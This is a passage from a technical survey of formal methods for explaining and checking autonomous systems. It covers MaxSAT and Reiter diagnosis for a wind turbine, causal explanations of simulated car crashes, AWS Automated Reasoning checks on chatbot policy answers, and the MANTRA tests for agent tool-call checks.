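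The logic doesn't favour the seemingly obvious answer, "pedestrian detected", over the rule to stop. With the assumptions as listed, the vehicles can proceed if there is no pedestrian, or if there is a pedestrian but no rule to stop. The algorithm attributes the conflict to whichever of these two assumptions has the higher weight. The paper doesn't report the weights it used.

The weights are also easy to set the wrong way round. The turbine algorithm removes the assumption with the highest weight first, but Alkhiyami and colleagues describe a weight as a penalty for removing an assumption, which suggests that assumptions with high weights should be kept. Weights work that way in weighted MaxSAT, a version of SAT with hard and soft clauses in which the solver tries to satisfy soft clauses with the greatest total weight. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum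 Satisfiability* (2026), for example, uses such weights to express how much a user cares about each preference. Suppose an engineer gives the rule to stop for pedestrians a weight of 10, because it is so important, and the detected pedestrian a weight of 1. The turbine algorithm would return the rule as the explanation, whereas a MaxSAT solver would keep the rule and drop the assumption that a pedestrian was detected.

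Making the rule hard would prevent this, which seems sensible for a safety rule. But then the algorithm could never flag a badly written rule, such as one that makes a vehicle stop for pedestrians on the far pavement.

### Reiter's search for faulty components

The idea of restoring consistency by giving up assumptions goes back to Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. Reiter's assumptions are that each component of a device works. The engineer needs a description of how the device behaves when its components work, and an observation that contradicts it, but no statistics on which parts tend to fail. A diagnosis is a minimal set $\Delta$ of components such that

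$$\text{description} \cup \text{observation} \cup \{\text{faulty}(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\lnot\text{faulty}(c) : c \notin \Delta\}$$

is consistent.

Reiter's example is a circuit that adds three bits using two exclusive-or gates, $X_1$ and $X_2$, two and-gates, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and an or-gate, $O_1$. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, but it returns 1 and 0. The wrong sum bit means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ can't both be working. The wrong carry bit means that $X_1$, $A_2$ and $O_1$ can't all be working. A diagnosis has to include at least one gate from each conflict, which leaves three possibilities: $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_2, A_2\}$ and $\{X_2, O_1\}$. The same hitting-set duality links conflicts to diagnoses and sufficient reasons to contrastive ones.

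Reiter's algorithm finds all three by building a tree. It gets the conflict $\{X_1, X_2\}$ from a solver and follows both branches. If $X_1$ is faulty, everything is consistent, so that branch ends in a diagnosis. If $X_2$ is faulty, the solver returns the other conflict, and the algorithm branches again. It drops the branch in which $X_1$ is faulty too, because $X_1$ alone was already enough, and the other two branches give the remaining diagnoses. The whole search takes five calls to the solver. (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the algorithm as published could miss some diagnoses, and corrected it.)

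The turbine algorithm follows a single branch of such a tree, so it needs less computation but may remove more assumptions than necessary. If it ran on the adder with the highest weight on $X_2$ and the next highest on $X_1$, it would remove $X_2$, find that a conflict remained, remove $X_1$ and return both, although $X_1$ alone would have been enough. A core that isn't minimal can cause the same problem. If a core for the turbine included the healthy battery, and the battery had the highest weight, the explanation would be "battery and wind". Alkhiyami and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee one. An extra pass would guarantee it by putting each removed assumption back in turn and leaving it in if the pictures still agree. The researchers leave finding all minimal explanations to future work.

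Even a complete list of explanations doesn't settle which one to give. Reiter notes that engineers usually prefer a single fault, since components normally fail independently, and that further measurements can rule out rival diagnoses. Neither helps to choose between the pedestrian and the rule, because each is a sufficient explanation alone and both are really there. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects diagnosis with a measure of causal responsibility. A component scores 1 if assuming it alone is faulty restores consistency, and 1/2 if one other component has to be faulty as well. In the adder, $X_1$ scores 1, and $X_2$, $A_2$ and $O_1$ score 1/2. The pedestrian and the rule each score 1. Bertossi also points out that only variables an engineer has declared open to change can be causes, and that this choice depends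 on the application.

Alkhiyami and colleagues call their view "entirely different from diagnosis settings", though they grant that the reasoning is similar. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the two approaches differ in which assumptions may be given up, and this matters a great deal in practice. If an engineer applied Reiter's method to the park's simple model, in which a working turbine follows orders, the diagnosis would be a faulty turbine, and someone might send a repair crew to a machine that was protecting itself. If the engineer instead used the turbine's full description and the wind speed, the method would find no inconsistency and therefore no fault.

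Like soid, though, the turbine algorithm can't detect a broken sensor. If ice had caused a false wind reading, the algorithm would still return "the wind speed exceeds the threshold". An engineer could account for both high wind and a faulty sensor by replacing that assumption with two soft ones, that the sensor reads more than 100 m/s and that the sensor works. The core would then include the assumption that the sensor works, so a technician would know to check the sensor.

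### Explaining only what the observer doesn't know

Choosing between a fact and a rule based on the information the park already has is less arbitrary than using weights. If the park's software contains the rule about strong wind but has no wind data, the useful explanation is the wind speed. The rule is the useful explanation if the park has its own weather station but its software lacks the rule.

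Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They write the system's knowledge and the observer's beliefs as two sets of formulas, of which only the system's implies the surprising outcome. The algorithm finds the smallest set of the system's formulas that, when added to the observer's, makes them imply the outcome too. If the two sets contradict each other, it first removes a minimal set of the observer's beliefs. In the wind park, this could remove the belief that the turbine always follows orders, a belief that Alkhiyami and colleagues treat as hard.

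The method requires someone to know what the observer believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that this is unrealistic when a robot is helping a person, who can't be expected to write down everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to guess how the person's beliefs differ from the robot's. Knowing the observer's beliefs is less of a problem when the observer is a program, because an engineer can read the park's software, but it becomes a problem again when the explanation is passed on to a human operator.

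### How the time grows

Alkhiyami and colleagues made the turbine more detailed in three stages and, separately, increased the number of vehicles from 1 to 10.

| System | States in total | Steps ($k$) | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | 10 | 7 | 0.22 s |
| Turbine | 17 | 14 | 2.42 s |
| Turbine | 24 | 21 | 33.38 s |
| Turbine | 31 | 28 | 71.52 s |
| 1 vehicle | 9 | 11 | 0.07 s |
| 5 vehicles | 45 | 11 | 0.30 s |
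| 10 vehicles | 90 | 11 | 0.60 s |

Tripling the turbine's states multiplied the time by 325, while multiplying the number of vehicles by ten multiplied it by less than nine. The number of states therefore can't be the main cause of the slowdown. The vehicles are nearly separate problems of constant length, but each enlargement of the turbine added seven steps as well as more states, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A test with the turbine fixed at 10 states and $k$ raised to 28 would have helped.

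Alkhiyami and colleagues report correct explanations at every size, but each scenario has one obvious cause that was already in the list of assumptions. With four soft assumptions, an engineer can find the conflict by reading them. The paper doesn't test the method on hundreds of assumptions written by different teams, where it would be more useful.

They consider it infeasible to solve these formulas while a system is running, so they plan to compute and store explanations in advance for the problems they expect. That seems necessary for a vehicle that has to give a controller an explanation within a fraction of a second, but a park operator could often wait 72 seconds. Stored explanations also cover only foreseen conflicts, and an operator is most likely to need an explanation for an unforeseen one.

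## A neural car on an obstacle track: finding causes by re-running the system

A simulated car drives along a track scattered with round obstacles. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, scans the track ahead, and a neural network uses the scans to steer the car. On one track, the car crashes into obstacle 6. The wind turbine's engineers could write both of their machines as formulas, but a formula for this car would have to encode the network, the lidar and the car's motion over the whole drive. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech, Chockler and Vardi instead remove obstacles, run the simulation again and check whether the same crash happens.

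### What counts as a cause

Their definitions come from actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular past event, rather than what usually causes such events. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes the world with variables and with equations that determine some variables from others. A context supplies the values that no equation determines. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

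Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain why this machinery is useful with a story about two children. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Let $ST$ and $BT$ mean that Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ that their rocks hit, and $BS$ that the bottle shatters:

$$SH = ST,\qquad BH = BT \land \lnot SH,\qquad BS = SH \lor BH.$$

In the context, both children throw. If an intervention stops Suzy's throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle anyway, so the simple test of whether the bottle would have survived without her throw fails to identify it as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the test to hold other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit, so the test can keep $BH$ false. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, which makes her throw a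 cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because $SH$ is true whatever he does.

This result depends on the variables for the hits. Without them, the two throws would look the same in the model. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model, and think people should argue about which model better represents the situation.

### Obstacles as switches

The causal model of the car has two levels. On the first level, each obstacle has a variable that is on if the obstacle is in its original place and off if it has been removed. On the second level, a single variable $O$ is true if the car crashes as it did before. The researchers find the value of $O$ by running the simulation with the chosen obstacles. The track's shape and the car's starting position stay the same in every run. The idea comes from ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) present in *Causal Explanations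 for Image Classifiers*. In ReX, each variable reveals or covers one pixel.

The method needs a definition of "the same crash". Elimelech and colleagues, who developed an earlier version of it, treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. They show that counting any crash would be too loose, because a few obstacles could then "explain" the crash into obstacle 6 by making the car hit something else. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, since removing almost any obstacle would count as a new outcome.

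The model leaves out everything that happens between the start and the crash, including the order in which the car meets the obstacles. It therefore contains no intermediate event, like Billy's miss, that a test could hold fixed. In this model, a cause is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Elimelech and colleagues needed a separate rule to exclude obstacles the car had never seen from their explanations.

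### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

Let $N$ be the set of all obstacles, and let $O(T)$ be the outcome when only the obstacles in $T$ are on the track.

- A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set $S$ for which $O(S)$ is true. These obstacles reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set $S$ for which $O(N \setminus S)$ is false. Removing these obstacles from the full track changes the outcome.

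In the example, {3, 5, 6} is a sufficient explanation. Obstacle 3 is not necessary by itself, because {1, 5, 6} is also sufficient and the car still hits obstacle 6 when only obstacle 3 is missing. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together would prevent the crash, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, although those two obstacles alone would not reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but Yaacov and colleagues set that explanation aside as uninteresting.

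An engineer who wants more examples of a rare failure can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) has a similar aim, but uses a language model to suggest which conditions to preserve and a simulator to check the resulting scenes. The sufficient explanation would mislead an engineer who wants to avoid the crash, because moving obstacle 3 leaves another sufficient set in place. The necessary explanation shows that obstacles 1 and 3 both have to be moved.

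Even then, the car may not finish the drive. $O$ is also false if the car hits a different obstacle, so a necessary explanation guarantees only that this crash does not happen.

### Choosing what to remove first

With 18 removable obstacles, there are 262,143 sets to try. An exhaustive search can start with the 18 single obstacles, then try the 153 pairs and the 816 triples, and stop at the first set whose removal changes the outcome. This works well if a small set is enough. To shorten the search, Yaacov and colleagues first estimate which obstacles matter most.

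They use the degree of responsibility, the measure that Bertossi applied to the gates of Reiter's adder. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, a candidate wins 11–0. Five other votes must change before a single vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. For the car, an obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have responsibility 1/2.

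Calculating these scores exactly would require the very search they are meant to shorten. The algorithm estimates them from a sample:

1. It removes random sets of obstacles and runs the simulation for each set, 50 times in the main experiments.
2. It keeps the sets that changed the outcome, and drops any that contain a smaller such set.
3. It scores each obstacle by the smallest remaining set that contains it, and ranks the obstacles.
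4. It removes the top obstacle, then the top two, and so on until the outcome changes.
5. It checks whether a smaller part of the removed set would have been enough.

Suppose only two random removals change the outcome, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The algorithm keeps {1, 3, 4} and gives each of its obstacles a score of 1/3. If it happens to rank them 4, 1, 3, the outcome changes only after all three are removed. The last step then finds that removing 1 and 3 is enough.

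A poor ranking lengthens the search but doesn't make the answer wrong. Yaacov and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm finds a necessary explanation, assuming that removing every obstacle prevents the crash. In their experiments, however, they kept the obstacle that the car hit in place, to rule out the uninteresting explanation that the car crashed because that obstacle was there. If the car still hit it with every other obstacle removed, the crash would have no necessary explanation among the other obstacles. They don't discuss this case.

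### Finding crashes to explain

A well-trained car seldom crashes, so engineers use falsification, an automated search for situations in which a system violates its specification. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit of the same name that does this. According to *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an engineer first defines a space of possible environments. VerifAI then picks one, simulates it, checks whether the system met its specification and uses the result to choose the next.

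The search can also improve the system. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), researchers connected VerifAI to a flight simulator to test TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. They then used the failures they found to retrain TaxiNet's network.

For the obstacle track, *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) treats the search for crashes as route planning. Each step changes the environment slightly, and the destination is an environment in which the car crashes. Elimelech and colleagues used this method to generate 32 crashes. They looked only for sufficient explanations, which typically contained two or three obstacles.

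### The results on 1,500 crashes

Yaacov and colleagues used two simulators, each with its own neural controller. LiteRacer is a lightweight program with a single car on a track, and MetaDrive simulates driving on roads. They built twelve tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, and generated 100 crashes on each track, with 15 to 19 obstacles.

The ranking reduced the number of simulation runs in every setting, but not always by much. Averaged over the published settings, finding a necessary explanation in LiteRacer took about 370 runs, compared with 620 for exhaustive search. In MetaDrive it took about 650, compared with 800. On curved MetaDrive roads with 19 obstacles, the ranking saved only 16 of 340 runs.

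They also tested whether the explanations help to repair a scene, which means finding a similar scene in which the car avoids the crash. Their method uses a third of its runs to find necessary explanations, and the rest to randomly change only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes to the whole scene and with DeCaF, a method from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier runs which inputs lead to failure, uses this to propose changes, and replays each proposal in the simulator.

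With 400 runs per crash, their method and random search succeeded every time in LiteRacer, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder. With 100 runs, the success rates there were:

| Road | Necessary explanations | Random search | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 87% | 74% | 59% |
| Straight | 74% | 38% | 27% |
| Mixed | 80% | 60% | 54% |

Random search is the more informative comparison. Ghazal and colleagues designed DeCaF for signals that vary over time, such as a car's throttle and brake, and on these roads it did worse than random search. The success rates may also be too high, because a crash into another obstacle may count as a success. The paper describes the task as finding a scene in which the car passes, but measures success by whether the car avoids the original failure.

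The new method also changed the scenes less. When all three methods succeeded with 400 runs, its scenes were on average the closest to the original in 74 of 75 settings. On most tracks, 400 runs took between 7 and 20 minutes. Random search took about as long, and DeCaF took longer.

### One empty track or every possible track

A sufficient explanation is a weaker claim than a sufficient reason, like the sets of pixels that VeriX found for the taxiing aircraft. Even if obstacles could only be present or absent, a set $S$ would be a sufficient reason only if

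$$O(T) \text{ is true for every } T \text{ with } S \subseteq T \subseteq N.$$

A sufficient explanation requires this only for $T = S$. The two conditions would be equivalent if adding obstacles could never prevent a crash, but an extra obstacle might make the car swerve early and avoid obstacle 6.

Image classifiers show the same effect. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a network that recognised a ladybug from a small part of a photograph. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the network classified it as a young newt. They prove that an explanation is equivalent to a sufficient reason if it holds against every possible background.

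Yaacov and colleagues describe a sufficient explanation as enough to cause a failure "even if all other elements are changed or removed", but their definition covers only removal. An engineer who keeps obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and moves the others therefore has to run each new scene to see whether the car still crashes.

If an explanation contains 3 of 19 obstacles, the other 16 can each be present or absent, which gives 65,536 backgrounds. Checking them all would take about 27 hours on one processor at 1.5 seconds per run, a typical speed in these experiments. If the obstacles could also move, no number of runs would cover every position. A solver can cover a whole range of positions, but it needs a formula for the system.

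Necessary explanations lose much less from being checked by individual runs. If obstacles can only be present or absent, a necessary explanation is the same as a contrastive reason. One run shows that removing both obstacles 1 and 3 changes the outcome, and two more show that removing either alone does not. As with soid's "might" questions, a single case is enough to prove that something can happen.

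The hitting-set duality between sufficient and necessary explanations no longer holds in general, though. Kelly and Chockler show that a sufficient explanation tested against a single background need not overlap with every necessary one, unless revealing more of the input never undoes the system's result. An engineer therefore can't derive one kind from the other and has to search for each separately.

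In return, the investigator only needs to be able to run the controller, not see its code or weights, and the network's size matters only because it affects how long each run takes. Closed-loop verification can take much longer. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) verified a model racing car that uses a neural network to interpret 21 lidar beams. Proving that it would get round one corner, over five seconds of driving, took about 150 to 230 hours. Their result covers every starting position in a small area, with 95 percent confidence, while each of Yaacov's simulations covers one drive.

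### When the simulator becomes the encoding

In these experiments the simulated car is the system under investigation, so no detail is lost in encoding it. If an investigator uses a simulator to explain a crash on a real road, the simulator becomes the encoding. Its models of tyres, lidar beams and pedestrians are assumptions about the world, and they may be harder to inspect than a formula because they are spread throughout a large program.

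Two simulators can easily disagree about whether a crash happens. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The outcomes matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another, and in most of those matches nothing went wrong. Only 1.7 percent of all scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. Yaacov and colleagues present MetaDrive as the high-fidelity simulator of their two, but Sorokin and colleagues classify it as low-fidelity. Similar results in Yaacov and colleagues' two simulators are therefore weak evidence about real cars.

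Formulas can also leave out conditions that affect the real system. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified several neural controllers for a model racing car and then tested them in a real hallway. One verified controller drove safely in nine of ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, but in none of ten with the hallway unaltered. Reflected lidar beams made walls seem to disappear, and the formula did not model reflections.

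Like soid, the method assumes a deterministic system. With sensor noise, removing obstacles 1 and 3 might only make the crash less likely, and an investigator would have to run each scene many times to measure the difference, as when replaying a language-model agent. After a real accident, someone must also reconstruct the scene before re-running it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, avoids this step by working only from the incident recording. But a recording cannot show what the vehicle would have done without one of the obstacles.

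## Written rules and language models: checking answers and actions against a policy

Many companies use a language model to answer questions about refunds, loans or parental leave. A wrong answer can be costly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which was held responsible in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot. A language model is far too large to encode as a formula, but an engineer can encode the written rules of the company's policy instead. A solver can then check each answer against those rules, whatever produced it.

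Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to all customers since August 2025.

### From a refund policy to rules

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service first uses a language model to extract variables and logical rules from the company's policy document. Each variable has a type (true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one value from a fixed list) and a description in plain English. The rules use a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers.

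An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the service, which most of them helped to build at AWS, and try it on Ryanair's refund policy. Three parts of that policy, slightly simplified, are enough to follow the whole process:

- **No-show rule:** if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
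- **Boarding rule:** a passenger whom the airline refused to board gets a refund.
- **Delay rule:** a passenger may get a refund if departure is at least five hours late.

Let $O$ mean that the flight operated, $T$ that the passenger travelled, $D$ that the airline denied them boarding and $R$ that they are due a refund. The language model turned the no-show and boarding rules into

$$(O \land \lnot T) \to \lnot R \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to R.$$

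These rules contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then left. The airline meant the boarding rule as an exception, but it put the exceptions in a different part of the document, and the language model did not connect them. An and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. Adding $\lnot D$ to the conditions of the no-show rule removes the contradiction.

The delay rule is ambiguous. It could cover everyone whose flight is five hours late, or only those who gave up and did not travel. With $h$ for the delay in hours, the two readings are

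$$h \ge 5 \to R \qquad\text{and}\qquad (h \ge 5 \land \lnot T) \to R.$$

A solver can show where two readings of a rule differ by finding an assignment that satisfies one and violates the other, such as one describing a passenger who waited six hours, flew, and got no refund. It cannot determine which reading the airline intended. An and colleagues conclude that people should resolve such ambiguities. They also found other ambiguities, such as what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

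Suppose the airline chooses the narrower reading. Most delayed flights operate in the end, so a passenger who gave up after six hours now falls under both the delay rule and the no-show rule, and the no-show rule needs another exception. The rules also say nothing yet about passengers who waited and flew. The airline may consider it obvious that they get no refund, but a rule about people who did not travel implies nothing about people who did. The complete set is:

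$$\begin{aligned}
&(O \land \lnot T \land \lnot D \land h < 5) \to \lnot R\\
&D \to R\\
&(h \ge 5 \land \lnot T) \to R\\
&(T \land \lnot D) \to \lnot R
\end{aligned}$$

Such repairs are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* discusses a policy that grants parental leave to all full-time employees but should require more than 12 months of service. One suggested fix is to add a rule that denies leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less. If the old rule stays in place, the two rules contradict each other for those employees, a mistake the same page warns about later. Another suggested fix is to add the 12-month condition to the old rule. That avoids the contradiction but leaves no rule that makes newer employees *ineligible*, so the policy needs both changes.

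### Checking one answer

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises $P$ (the facts of the case) and a claim $C$. The solver then checks them against the policy's rules $M$.

| Result | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | $M$ contradicts $P$ | Under the unrepaired rules: any answer to a passenger denied boarding on a flight that left |
| Valid | $M$ and $P$ imply $C$ | "You gave up after six hours, so you get a refund" |
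| Invalid | $M$ and $P$ imply $\lnot C$ | "You boarded normally and flew six hours late, so you get a refund" |
| Satisfiable | $M$ and $P$ imply neither | "Your flight was six hours late, so you get a refund" |

The service tests for "impossible" first, because contradictory premises would otherwise make every claim valid. The empty "would" answer in the car crash had the same problem. For a valid or invalid claim, the service returns the rules responsible. For a satisfiable one, it returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. In the last example, these scenarios could differ in whether the passenger travelled, so the chatbot could ask about that.

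The translation is the weak step, so three language models each produce one, and a solver compares them. An and colleagues define the confidence in a pair of premises $P$ and claim $C$ as the share of translations that imply "if $P$, then $C$" without contradicting $P$. By default, the service requires all three translations to meet this condition. Suppose that two models translate the last example as it stands and the third adds that the passenger flew. The broad claim then scores 2/3, and the service reports an ambiguous translation. The narrower claim about a passenger who flew scores 3/3, although only one model proposed it, because the broad claim implies it.

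The solver is most useful when rules interact. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with \$35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. With the ordinary senior discount, the visit costs \$35.75. But the visitor can buy \$15 of credit for \$9, which reduces the discount yet lowers the total to about \$35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper option. This result depends on how the policy's sentence about tax is encoded. If the 10 percent tax applied to the admission fee instead of the visitor's spending, the visit would cost about \$35.94 with the credit, and the chatbot would be right. The encoding may not settle which amount is taxed, since its variable for the final fee includes tax in only one of the two printed scenarios.

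A valid result also covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service may find the claim valid. The service lists the parts it could not translate, but it does not block anything, so the company's software has to act on what it reports.

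### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertises up to 99 percent accuracy for the service. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises this accuracy "at detecting correct responses", while *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) calls it verification accuracy. Neither explains how AWS measured it. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, adds that the figure applies to unambiguous translations.

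An and colleagues report a similar figure for a quantity they call soundness:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}.$$

The team tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. Two thirds of the answers were correct. The team made most of the wrong ones by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. The service approved a wrong answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4 percent. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 decisions on correct answers, or 15 percent. If accuracy means the share of all decisions that were right, it was 42 percent.

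High soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve. A checker that approves nothing is perfectly sound, as An and colleagues acknowledge. A checker that approves *everything* would be 99 percent sound for a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time. The share of wrong answers that get through is more informative:

| Method | Soundness | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
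| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% |

The best method depends on what happens to an answer that is not approved. An and colleagues point out that the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent, but each check takes 5 to 15 seconds.

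The quality of the revised answers is also unclear. On the test set, the service approved 123 answers after up to ten revisions. An and colleagues had other automatic judges assess the results and report soundness of 90 and 94 percent. By their definition of soundness, one judge rejected about 53 of the 123 answers and another about 32. The judges therefore agreed with the service much less than the percentages suggest, although they make mistakes too, and the stricter one had approved only a third of correct answers in the earlier test.

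The main test used policies that nobody had corrected by hand. For Ryanair's policy, several hours of manual correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45 percent and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to zero. But there were only 18 wrong answers, and a service that approved one wrong answer in ten would approve none of the 18 about 15 percent of the time. Only about a third of the test questions were held out while people corrected the policy. All these results come from Amazon's own team, and its extended version of the main dataset is not public.

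### How often a translation misstates the rule

A solver cannot detect when a well-formed formula means something different from the sentence it was translated from. How often this happens varies widely with the text and the model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) examined 3,000 translations into logic by language models. Of these, 1,288 were malformed, which software can detect. Of the other 1,712 translations, 692 matched the reference, so about 60 percent of the well-formed translations were wrong.

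*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined only steps of written arguments that had already passed a Z3 check. Of 50 translations, 46 were faithful. The errors included reading "or" as "one or the other but not both" and applying a statement to more things than the text did.

The best models of late 2026 do much better on mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate textbook statements into Lean. An automatic judge rejected some of the translations, but the paper estimates that at most one or two of GPT-6 Astra's rejected translations and about four of Claude Opus 5.5's contained real errors. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training. A company policy is also harder to translate in one respect, because its terms rarely have exact definitions. Even a perfect translator could not tell from Ryanair's sentence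 whether passengers who flew are entitled to a refund.

#### Translating repeatedly

Repeated translation catches mistakes that vary between attempts. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, had a model translate each text ten times and used Z3 to group the equivalent results. A group much larger than the rest was usually right, but when the translations were scattered, the right one was often in a smaller group. They used such groups to train a small model, which matched the reference on its first attempt for 44 percent of texts and at least once in ten attempts for 55 percent. Voting among those ten attempts could not have helped with the other 45 percent, because none of the attempts matched the reference.

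Many models mistranslate some of the same texts. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times. On average, 75 percent of first attempts were right, but for one requirement only 17 percent were, and four of the six models got it wrong all five times. If three such models made the same mistake, Amazon's service would give the wrong translation full confidence.

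#### Reviewing and testing

A second language model can review the translation, but it may approve nearly every translation, right or wrong. In *FOL-Proof*'s tests, two judges built on the Mistral and Phi models accepted over 96 percent of correct translations and rejected only 5 and 10 percent of wrong ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a pipeline that numbers every requirement and checks that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a requirement. A model that sees only the rule then describes it in English, and the pipeline compares this description with the original. This should expose a missing exception, but it would not expose the ambiguity in the delay rule, because the broad formula translates back into much the same sentence.

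Human reviewers can read Amazon's rules in structured English generated from templates, so no language model can distort the rules at that stage. The amount of text is a problem, though, since one 274-page document became 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Reviewers also miss errors, and the review in *Beyond Compilation* overlooked about one in six.

Test cases are easier to judge than formulas. Amazon's service uses the solver to generate scenarios that the rules allow, such as a passenger who flew six hours late and got no refund, and a person marks each as possible or not. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that also proposes changes to the rules until the customer's tests pass. A person has to approve the changes and needs to check more than the test results, because a wrong rule can pass the tests.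 If the only failing test concerns a part-time employee with eight months of service, a rule that excludes part-time employees with exactly eight months would pass it.

### Checking the checks on an agent

An agent that can place orders or change records can break a policy without making a false statement. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to build tests for such agents. Its example is a manual for buying office hardware. If a monitor is in stock, the agent must have a warehouse worker fetch it and must not create a purchase order.

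From the manual and a list of the agent's tools, a language model writes a task and a set of checks on the sequence of tool calls. Separately, it writes a world model, which states the conditions under which each tool may be used and what the tool changes. Either could be wrong, so MANTRA translates both into SMT and searches for disagreements. As with the wind turbine, each step gets its own variables. If $t_i$ is the tool called at step $i$, the world model's rule for assigning a worker is

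$$t_i = \text{assign} \to (\text{in stock}_i \land \text{assigned}_{i+1}),$$

and a check that the agent looks at the inventory first is

$$\bigvee_{i<j} (t_i = \text{look up} \land t_j = \text{assign}).$$

The forward search looks for a sequence that passes every check but uses a tool when the world model forbids it. For example, the world model might require an inventory lookup before a worker is assigned, while the checks require only the assignment. The solver would return a sequence with no lookup, which suggests that the checks are too lax or the world model is too strict. The backward search takes one check at a time and looks for a sequence that the world model allows but that fails only that check. If it finds one, the check may be too strict. A language model proposes a repair for each conflict, and the solver runs again.

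The printed formulas have two gaps. The check on the inventory lookup would accept an agent that assigns a worker, looks up the stock and then assigns a worker again. The forward search looks for forbidden uses only of tools the checks mention, and assumes the agent uses all other tools correctly. If the checks for a monitor in stock never mention purchase orders, the search cannot detect that an agent could order a second monitor and still pass. The backward search cannot find a missing check either.

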